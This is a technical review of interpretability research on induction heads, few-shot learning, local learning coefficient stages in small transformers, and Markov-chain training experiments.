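Olsson and colleagues trained a one-layer and a two-layer model with smeared keys and compared each with an ordinary model. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, but the ordinary one did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

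The modification to the one-layer model adds only one parameter per head, twelve in all, so a one-layer model's usual lack of in-context learning can't be due to its small size. The experiment is weaker evidence about induction specifically, because smeared keys let any head use pairs of neighbouring tokens for any purpose. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, but allow that bigger models may have other mechanisms.

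### Removing heads one at a time

The most direct evidence comes from ablation. In the small models, Olsson and colleagues removed each head in turn, at checkpoints throughout training, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations. Simply deleting a head would also change where later heads attend, so they ran each text through the model twice:

1. In the first run, they recorded every head's attention weights and discarded the predictions.
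2. In the second run, they set one head's output to zero and forced all the heads to use the recorded attention weights.

The difference in loss measures what the head contributes through the information it copies, but not its influence on other heads' attention. This understates the importance of a previous-token head, because the induction head still attends to the right place without it.

In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The researchers also tested whether removing a head reverses the phase change. Let $L_{\text{start}}$ and $L_{\text{end}}$ be the lists of 10,000 token losses at the two ends of the window. For each head $h$ at each checkpoint, they calculated

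$$\frac{L_{\text{end}}-L_{\text{start}}}{\lVert L_{\text{end}}-L_{\text{start}}\rVert}\cdot\left(L_{\text{without }h}-L_{\text{with }h}\right)$$

A negative value means that removing the head pushes the model's predictions back towards where they were before the phase change. Induction heads had negative values. The researchers could not explain a few odd results. In the six-layer attention-only model, for example, a head that was not an induction head had a similar effect late in training.

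This method suits attention-only models well because the heads' contributions to the logits add up, apart from a rescaling. In models with MLP layers, an MLP might combine the outputs of two heads or work with either one alone, and removing a single head then gives a misleading measure of its importance.

MLPs seem to matter for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small open models, removing the MLP in the top induction head's layer hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the measure of copying changed by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it removes a whole MLP layer but only a single head.

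### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models, where the cost would have been much higher. They graded their evidence by model size, separately for a weak claim and a strong one:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
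| Induction heads contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

For large models, the strong claim thus depends mainly on changes happening at the same time, and their timing is known only roughly. Four of the six full-scale models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so each has only one between 2.5 and 5 billion. The small models have about 40 in their window.

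Each model was trained only once, so the study can't show how much the timing varies by chance. Models trained on the same corpus also saw the same texts in the same order, so an unusual run of repetitive text could have triggered the change in all of them at once. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models trained on books changed in the same way. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later examined seven Pythia models, which were trained on a different corpus. Induction heads appeared in all of them at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens.

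A harder problem is that other mechanisms may form at the same time as induction heads. Induction heads require composition, and the phase change could be the point at which a model learns to compose layers in general. Larger models have more heads and can therefore support more kinds of composition, which together might explain more of the improvement in in-context learning than induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative explanation.

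Later work has found heads that would fit the description. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching" heads, which help induction heads when what follows a token depends on the wider context. Ablating one of them substantially reduced the attention that an induction head in a later layer paid to the right tokens. These experiments used fully trained models, so they don't show whether such heads form during the phase change.

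### The constant in-context learning score

After the phase change, the in-context learning score barely moves, even when Olsson and colleagues measure it at the 8,192nd token instead of the 500th. In-context learning may still be developing, though, because the loss at the 50th token continues to fall during training. The model must then achieve the same 0.4-nat reduction when it already predicts the easier tokens well, which probably takes more sophisticated mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore regard the case for induction heads as stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. They could not explain why the growing ability and the growing difficulty cancel out so exactly.

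*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard transformer, one started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers during training, and one applied a block of layers twice. Loss dropped more between the 50th and 500th tokens in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, partly because they were worse at predicting early tokens. The looped model even had a higher loss than the standard model throughout the text.

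### Which heads carry few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also explain few-shot learning, the narrower kind of in-context learning in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. They argued that an induction head in a large model could match tokens that are similar but not identical, and so continue a pattern by analogy.

In one test from "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", each line of a prompt contained two words and a number that depended on the words' categories, such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3". At the colon before a new number, one head in a 13-billion-parameter model put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. The same head also copied random sequences, so it met the strict definition of an induction head. The researchers did not test whether the model needed this head for the task.

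Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used ablations to test whether in-context learning depends on induction heads. In one task, the model labeled four-letter sequences "Foo" if they had a repeating pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. Given ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the outputs of the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by their averages lowered accuracy to 59.7%. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%.

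They also left the heads in place and blocked only the heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy was then 65.3%, so most of the damage came from losing the induction pattern itself. In ordinary language tasks, models benefited little from the examples once their induction heads were ablated.

Yin and Steinhardt reached a different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues had described in 2024. These heads produce a representation of the task, such as "give the antonym", and adding it to the model's internal vectors can make the model perform the task without any examples. To find them, the researchers take prompts for a task $t$ and shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts,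 $\bar a^{\,t}$, and measure how much this helps:

$$S_{\text{FV}}=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's output, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$.

Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score, and in seven of the models the two groups did not overlap. The scores are still correlated. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

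This correlation affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads in order of their induction scores, few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

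The result was reversed for the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed in larger models. Kapl and colleagues found the same split in all three of their models. The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the standard one did, even for few-shot accuracy.

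Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues is therefore about definitions. They measured the gain from a longer text, which induction heads do contribute to, but had only a few examples linking that gain to few-shot learning.

Different definitions of in-context learning can't explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. One likely reason is that they did not spare function-vector heads. Another is that their prompts contain the labels "Foo" and "Bar", so a head that finds a similar example can copy its label, while many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks call for a word that isn't in the prompt. Copying tasks do seem to depend heavily on induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models recall the items of a list in order. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating 50 induction heads reduced the probability of recalling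 the next item from 0.98 to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90.

Sparing the function-vector heads also spares the heads that score highly on both measures, so the experiment shows that these heads are important but not which of their functions matters. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment suggests that the induction pattern matters. But a head might collect information about the task by attending to the answers in earlier examples, and blocking would disrupt that too.

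### Training with less copying, or more

Changing the training itself gets around some of these problems. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model that had little reason to learn induction. They left out of the loss every position $j$ whose token completes a pair that has already occurred in the text:

$$\mathcal M=\{\,j:\ (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\}$$

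This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. The model still read them but was not trained to predict them. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Removing the same number of tokens from the loss at random made almost no difference (93.5%).

The phase change disappeared in the modified model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, most of them in a sudden spike. Only one head did so in the modified model, and it developed gradually. The modified model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as naming a country's capital, and it began learning them at about the same time as the ordinary model.

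On 34 such tasks with five examples each, the modified model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. The right answer sometimes appeared among the examples, so the ordinary model got some answers right by copying. When the researchers excluded those cases, the modified model led by 22.1% to 15.1%. The modified model still formed function-vector heads and needed them for these tasks, which makes it less likely that these heads depend on a burst of induction heads earlier in training.

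Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the in-context learning score using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. Even the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement on these texts. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems to be mostly an improvement in copying.

However, the accuracies are low, and one strong prefix-matching head and some weaker ones remained. The experiment shows that few-shot learning can develop without the phase change, but not that it can develop without any induction heads. The main comparison used one seed, though two more seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter run gave similar results.

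Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short random sequences, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. The models showed more induction-head activity, but their few-shot performance did not reliably improve. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the best 1-billion-parameter model was the one trained only on natural text. Models trained only on natural text also lost the largest share of their performance when their top induction heads were ablated. Sabry and Belz infer that the extra induction heads in the other models were largely redundant.

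This evidence does not fully settle whether induction in the looser sense, by analogy, underlies few-shot learning. Function-vector heads might perform an abstract kind of induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a large overlap between these heads and "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables such as ABA or ABB. It also tests the idea in Gemma 2-2B, where adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on the ABA rule and from 11% to 89% on ABB.

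If the function vector carries what the symbolic induction heads would have computed, removing those heads should not lower accuracy once the model has the vector. Without the heads, accuracy stayed at 89% for ABB but fell to 65% for ABA, so the vector only partly replaced them there.

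## Five stages in a two-layer language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a small transformer and measured it at short intervals to put n-gram learning and the development of attention heads on one timeline. The n-gram studies compared models' predictions with corpus counts but rarely looked at attention heads, and Olsson and colleagues followed the heads without tracking n-grams. The transformer has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters. It trained on part of the Pile for 50,000 steps of 100 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 5 billion tokens in all. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth one for most of their analysis. They kept the learning rate constant, so the learning-rate schedule can't explain any sudden change in the model.

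They also placed the boundaries between stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can vary before the loss rises. They checked what the model had learned in each stage, including n-grams and heads, only after the boundaries were set. This makes it harder to draw the boundaries around the changes one hopes to find.

### The local learning coefficient

Some changes to a network's weights leave its loss the same. The more such changes there are, the more degenerate the loss is around those weights. The local learning coefficient measures degeneracy by volume. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of all nearby weight settings whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. The coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does:

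$$\lambda(w^*)=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

In a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $V(\varepsilon)=2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides this width by $2^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the coefficient is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient.

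When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions add, so $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ has a coefficient of 1. Steepness does not affect the coefficient, because a loss of $100w^2$ makes the range ten times narrower at every $\varepsilon$ but the range still shrinks at the same rate. The coefficient is therefore somewhat like a count of the parameters in use, with each ordinary parameter counting as one half. It is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated loss is halved.

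Nobody can calculate this volume directly for millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by sampling weights near each checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big),\qquad p(w)\propto\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ training examples, $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $w^*$. The one-weight examples show why the formula works. If we ignore $\gamma$, the average loss of the samples is $1/(2n\beta)$ when the loss is $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ when it is $w^4$. Multiplying these averages by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 and 1/4 again.

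The researchers drew the samples by taking ordinary gradient steps and adding random noise to each one. They ran 20 chains of 200 steps per checkpoint, and used the same batches and noise every time to make the curve smoother.

The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum, but the method estimates it during training, when the model is not at one. The estimates are still stable if $\gamma$ is large enough, though no one has fully explained why. Their absolute size depends on the sampler's settings, so the rises and falls of the curve are more informative than its height.

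### Why a plateau counts as a boundary

The reason for using plateaus comes from singular learning theory, the statistician Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same predictions. A Bayesian learner spreads its probability over all possible weights and shifts it as data come in. After $n$ examples, most of the probability is in the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

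$$F_n\approx n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda(w^*)\log n$$

Suppose one region has a loss of 2.0 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 1.9 and a coefficient of 20. With 100 examples, the free energies are about 246 and 282, so the learner is in the simpler region despite its higher loss. With 1,000 examples, they are about 2,069 and 2,038, so the learner is in the more accurate region. The switch happens at around 650 examples, and the coefficient is constant before and after it.

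Hoogland and colleagues treat a plateau in the estimated coefficient as a resting point of this kind and the stretch between two plateaus as a developmental stage. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked a boundary wherever the slope came close to zero.

This is an analogy, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. Earlier work on small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) gives it some support, since both kinds of learning went through abrupt transitions that were visible in the coefficient. The general relationship between the two remains unknown.

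### From bigrams to the induction circuit

The method divided the run into five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Tokens by the end | Change in loss (nats) | Change in coefficient | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | −2.33 | +26.4 | predictions match corpus bigrams |
| N-gram | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | −1.22 | +22.5 | common n-grams, use of position |
| Previous-token | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
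| Induction | 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads, in-context learning |
| Final | 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | −0.34 | +1.77 | none identified |

About four fifths of the total fall in loss happens before the previous-token stage. The induction stage runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens into training, towards the early end of the window that Olsson and colleagues give for their small models.

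The evidence for the bigram stage is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the corpus bigram frequencies, averaged over 5,000 positions. This can't go below the entropy of the bigram distribution, and the excess is the KL divergence between the two. The excess was smallest near step 900, at about 0.3 nats. By then the model had become much better at finishing words such as "te/ll" and "ab/out" (the slash marks a token boundary). Hoogland and colleagues found that setting the positional embedding (the learned vectors that encode each token's position) to zero made almost no difference to the loss before step 900, so the model was not yet using position.

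The tokenizer probably makes this stage more distinct. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-2's, so it splits many ordinary words into pieces and individual bigrams occur more often.

In the n-gram stage, zeroing the positional embedding began to hurt the model's performance. The embeddings of the 1,024 positions also became more orderly. At step 6,400, one direction accounted for 94.2% of their variance, compared with about 61% for a random walk. The embeddings therefore lay roughly along a line, possibly a curve, which makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

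To measure n-grams, the researchers needed a list of common ones. They took the tokens of GPT-2's full vocabulary and cut each of them up with the small tokenizer, so that a frequent word that is one token for GPT-2 becomes an n-gram for the small model. For each length $n$ they kept the first 1,000. Their n-gram score is

$$\frac{\text{average loss at position } n \text{ of ordinary text}}{\text{average loss on the last token of the common } n\text{-grams}}$$

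The score rose sharply for 3-grams and 4-grams during this stage. Better use of context alone would have improved both losses, so the model was learning these sequences in particular. Because GPT-2's tokens don't extend across word boundaries, the score shows that the model had learned to spell common words, such as "L/in/ux" and "h/on/or/able", but doesn't test whether it had learned phrases.

Over the next two stages, two of the eight first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token. During the induction stage, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose and the in-context learning score fell. The model also got better at predicting the later tokens of "D/urs/ley" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where Olsson and colleagues had seen the same effect.

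A single run thus passes through states that resemble the finished models of Elhage and colleagues with zero, one and two layers.

### The circuit's heads connect before they work

The induction heads' attention patterns changed mainly after step 8,500, but their weights had begun to change much earlier. Hoogland and colleagues tracked K-composition with a score that they calculated from the weights alone:

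$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head's keys read from the same directions in the residual stream that the earlier head writes to. The score started to rise during the n-gram stage for the pairs of heads that would later form the induction circuit. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, put the start of the rise at around step 2,000 and noted that it steepens near step 8,500. The connection between these heads was therefore developing for about 6,500 steps, or 670 million tokens, before the induction stage began.

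Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place before outputs or attention patterns measurably change. This fits the induction heads well but the previous-token heads less so, because some first-layer heads already attended slightly more to the previous token during the n-gram stage.

The early connection makes the phase change look more gradual than it does from the model's behaviour. An induction head can only help once every part of the circuit works well enough, so the loss may barely change while the parts improve separately. Dating the start of the circuit by the prefix-matching score alone would put it thousands of steps too late.

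However, two heads can share directions in the residual stream for reasons unrelated to induction. The composition score compares whole matrices and doesn't show what information passes between the heads, or whether the model uses it. At step 4,000 the connection might be a partly formed induction circuit, or it might help predict n-grams. Blocking it then and measuring which predictions get worse would help distinguish these two possibilities.

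### The coefficient falls

During the previous-token stage, the coefficient fell by 1.57 while the loss continued to improve. The fall is small compared with the earlier rises, but it is surprising because one would expect a model to become more complex as it builds a new mechanism.

Current theory doesn't account for this fall in the coefficient. In the standard examples from singular learning theory, the learner moves to regions with a lower loss and a higher coefficient. The free-energy formula would also favour a move to a lower coefficient at the same loss, but an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled in the more complex region in the first place. Theories of deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze fully, likewise describe solutions that only become more complex.

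Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may involve interactions between heads, but they did not find a mechanism. They had a more specific possible explanation for a second model, a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression from examples in its input. Its coefficient fell by 12.3 in one stage and by 44.1 in the next. Over the same period, many weights in its normalisation layers shrank to almost zero. If such a weight is exactly zero, some later weights no longer affect the output, which lowers the coefficient. The weights did not reach exactly zero, though, and the researchers don't know how much of the fall this explains. They report no such shrinkage in the language model.

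The coefficient also fell in a one-layer language model trained for comparison, between steps 400 and 900. A one-layer model cannot build the induction circuit, so the fall in the two-layer model is less likely to be specific to that circuit. In both models, the fall came shortly before a bump in the loss curve.

### One head at a time

The coefficient of the whole model doesn't show which heads are changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) calculated a separate coefficient for each of the 16 heads in the same model. For each head, they froze all the other weights, so the volume in the definition covers only that head's weights. They could also replace the training text in the calculation with another kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much the head's weights matter for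 it.

To find out what each head does, the researchers replaced its output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. The model has two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one head that attends to the current token. The other eleven mostly store what they call multigrams, common token sequences that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. Clustering the curves alone grouped the heads much as the researchers had classified them by function. Heads that carry out a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many multigrams. The agreement is less impressive than it would be in a larger model, because each layer had only eight curves and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. However, clusters fitted to this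 run mostly carried over to three other runs.

The two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart, with head 1:7 preceding head 1:6. When the researchers ablated one head, the in-context learning score improved when the other formed. The single drop in the score during the induction stage therefore combines the effects of both heads forming. The heads also differed in function, with 1:6 mattering more for repeated patterns that involve punctuation and special characters, which are frequent in code.

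Heads also changed function. At step 8,500, the heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads still helped predict simple multigrams. This makes it more plausible that their early connection first served n-gram prediction and the model later reused it for induction. Another first-layer head helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient" at that step, but by the end of training it was mainly involved in matching brackets.

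The bracket matching depended on a second circuit. Head 1:5 in the second layer closes brackets and quotation marks, and for nested brackets it came to rely on information from the first-layer multigram heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues showed this by ablating those heads and letting the ablation affect the model's output only through 1:5, which increased the loss on nested brackets. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers began to rise during the induction stage, as the induction heads were forming.

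This is relevant to the alternative explanation that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling, which is that the phase change is the point where a model learns to combine its layers in general. In this model, at least one other circuit that spans both layers developed in the same window. The experiment doesn't show how much that circuit contributes to in-context learning.

The multigram heads may also explain why the coefficient fell. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured how much information these heads held about patterns that a one-layer model can predict. From around the previous-token stage, this amount declined relative to the heads' information about ordinary text. The first-layer heads seem to have stopped predicting some simple multigrams as second-layer heads began to predict them. For instance, head 0:0 initially predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", and head 1:0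 did so at the end of training. The coefficient would fall if the model was losing stored sequences faster than it was adding new structure. The timing fits, but the researchers did not show that the lost multigrams account for the size of the fall.

These changes continued after step 17,000, so the final stage was not as uneventful as the original measurements suggested.

### Mapping how token patterns separate

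Wang, Baker and colleagues looked at the same run from the side of the data. They asked which heads respond to which tokens, and whether tokens of the same type come to be handled alike. Their measure is the susceptibility of head $C$ to a token $y$ in a context $x$:

$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big)$$

For each of many small random changes to the head's weights, with everything else fixed, $\phi_C$ is the resulting rise in the overall loss $L$, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the one token. If the changes that harm the model overall also make this token less probable, the head was helping to predict it, and the susceptibility is negative. A positive value means the head was lowering the token's probability.

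Each token in its context gets a list of 16 numbers, one for each head. The researchers used UMAP, a program that places similar lists close together on a flat map, and coloured the points by type. The eight types include beginnings and ends of words, numbers, spaces and induction patterns. They counted a repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if its corpus bigram probability was at most 5%, which excludes most pairs that a corpus bigram predictor would get right.

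At step 900 the types were mixed together. The average susceptibilities of word beginnings and word ends changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, but the main body of the map still looked mixed at step 9,000. By step 17,500, induction patterns lay along one side of it and word ends along the other. The map had also thickened in that direction, the one most closely tied to the induction circuit. Among the induction patterns, the share of variance in this direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

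These percentages are small because nearly all the variation between tokens lies in a different direction, which reflects whether the heads as a group promote or suppress a token. That direction explained 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and still explained 95.2% at the end.

The average susceptibility for induction patterns began to change slowly at around step 2,000 and then rapidly at some point before step 10,000. The K-composition scores changed at almost the same times. K-composition is calculated from the weights alone, while susceptibility uses the loss on particular tokens, so their agreement strengthens the case that the early connection already had something to do with induction. The connection may also have played a role in predicting n-grams.

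The map also shows a development that the five stages leave out. From about step 1,000, tokens that follow a run of spaces drifted away from the others, and by step 9,000 some of them had formed a separate cluster, which Wang, Baker and colleagues call the "spacing fin". Its points are arranged by the number of preceding spaces, which suggests that the model had learned to count them, though the researchers do not yet know how. The fin may be large because the tokenizer produces many separate space tokens. UMAP can distort distances, so the researchers rely only on large features of the map. They found a similar overall layout in three other runs.

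### How well the stages hold up

Hoogland and colleagues trained the model with five different seeds, which changed its initial weights and the order of the data. All five runs had the first four stages. In three of them, the last stage split in two, but the estimates are noisy late in training, and the researchers draw no conclusions from the split.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues got less uniform results from three additional runs. Some of these had no stage in which the whole model's coefficient fell, although the multigram heads' coefficients always began to fall after the n-gram stage. Counting the original run, two of the four runs had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two had one of each.

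The estimator's settings may be part of the reason. When Wang, Hoogland and colleagues re-estimated the original model's coefficient with slightly different settings, the fall moved from steps 6,500–8,500 to about 5,500–8,000 on some kinds of text and flattened out on others. They attribute this more to the settings than to the texts. Hoogland and colleagues note that the boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time scale, and how close to zero the slope has to be.

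The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, gives different stage boundaries. It shows the transitions near steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500, and it keeps rising after the induction stage, when the coefficient has almost levelled off. The previous-token stage is therefore the least well established of the first four, because its starting point depends on the measure and the run, and the previous-token heads keep developing after it ends. The evidence that the model learns bigrams, then n-grams, then induction is stronger, because it also comes from measurements of the model's predictions and attention patterns.

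The one-layer model supports the early part of that order. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, it matched bigrams best and began to use position and improve on common n-grams, so this transition evidently doesn't depend on a second layer. But the transition fell on the second boundary in the one-layer model's coefficient curve instead of the first, so the same change in behaviour can look different in the coefficient.

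None of these language models had MLP layers. In Pythia, the first MLP layer contains the largest share of the bigram subnetwork that Chang and Bergen found, so a standard transformer may store its early statistics in different places than these models do and reach the stages at different times. The regression model did have MLP layers, and like the language model, it learned the best prediction from the current input alone before it learned to use the context. Each of its input sequences contained pairs $(x,y)$ that followed a new linear rule. In the first 1,000 of 500,000 steps, the model learned to answer close to zero, which is the best guess without using the earlier pairs. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to work out the rule from those pairs.

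### Whether degeneracy causes the changes

The stages in the coefficient coincide with changes inside the model, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. A new circuit changes which weights matter, so it would change the coefficient even if degeneracy had no influence on learning. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers". The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), describes the evidence as suggestive and leaves establishing a causal link to future work.

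In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter language model. They then intervened by training models that gave these tokens more or less weight in the loss. More weight made the circuit form earlier, and less weight delayed or prevented it, so the circuit needs the data they had identified. But giving a token more weight changes the gradients directly, so the circuit could form earlier even if degeneracy played no part.

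Another of their experiments comes closer to answering the causal question. Transformers learned to classify strings of brackets from training data that two solutions fit perfectly. A model could check that the brackets nest correctly, or only that there are equally many of each kind. At equal loss, the free-energy formula favours the solution with the lower coefficient. When Wang and Murfet adjusted the data to raise one solution's coefficient relative to the other's, the share of trained models that used each solution shifted. The theory predicts this if gradient descent behaves enough like Bayesian inference, which remains a hypothesis. But the adjusted data also changed the gradients, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of degeneracy either.

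## Markov-chain experiments and why training stalls at simpler predictors

It is hard to learn from real text why a model learns one predictor before another, because researchers can't change the bigram statistics of English without changing the rest of the language. They have more control over sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each current token.

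When small transformers train on such sequences, their loss falls in steps separated by long plateaus, each close to the loss of a simpler n-gram predictor.

### A new chain for every sequence

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, drew a new transition matrix for every training sequence, choosing each row uniformly at random from all possible probability distributions. Most of their chains had only two or three different tokens, and the sequences were 100 tokens long. Every token is equally common across all the chains, so a corpus unigram predictor can only guess uniformly, and a corpus bigram predictor does little better. To predict well, a model has to estimate the transition matrix from the current sequence.

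Suppose the tokens are A and B, and the sequence so far is A A B A B A. An in-context unigram predictor counts four As and two Bs. An in-context bigram predictor counts only what followed the earlier As, which was A once and B twice. If both add one to every count, so that no token gets a probability of zero, they give

$$\hat p_{\text{unigram}}(B)=\frac{2+1}{6+2}=\frac38,\qquad \hat p_{\text{bigram}}(B)=\frac{2+1}{3+2}=\frac35$$

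The two predictors therefore disagree about which token is likelier. In general, let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times token $j$ has followed token $i$ in the sequence, $N_i$ the total for all tokens that followed $i$, and $k$ the number of different tokens. The bigram estimate is then

$$\hat p(j\mid i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

When the rows are uniformly random, no predictor can do better than this, apart from a small correction for the first token. The unigram version is an approximation, because the token frequencies of a random chain don't follow an equally simple formula.

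### From counting tokens to counting pairs

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLP layers and measured the KL divergence between the models' predictions and those of each strategy. At first the predictions were uniform. The loss then dropped quickly to the level of the in-context unigram predictor and improved only slightly for a long time, until a second drop brought it close to the best possible value. On the plateau, the predictions were much closer to the unigram predictor's than to the bigram predictor's. At the second drop, they moved from the unigram predictor's towards the bigram predictor's. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the second drop came at different times.

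By the end of training, the two layers formed the standard induction circuit. Edelman and colleagues call it a statistical induction head because it averages over all earlier copies of the current token and so outputs a probability for each possible next token.

One-layer transformers never got past the unigram predictor, even with eight times as much training. Adding MLP layers or encoding positions differently didn't help.

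The researchers also trained models on chains in which the next token depends on the previous two. These models had three heads in each layer and read sequences of 200 tokens. They first made uniform predictions, then used in-context unigrams, then bigrams, and finally trigrams. Models with one head per layer did no better than bigram predictions.

A stage is easier to see when the predictors differ more. With a vocabulary of more than three tokens, sequences of length 100 were too short to separate unigram from bigram predictions, and the unigram stage became visible only when the researchers used length 200. The loss plateaued at both lengths.

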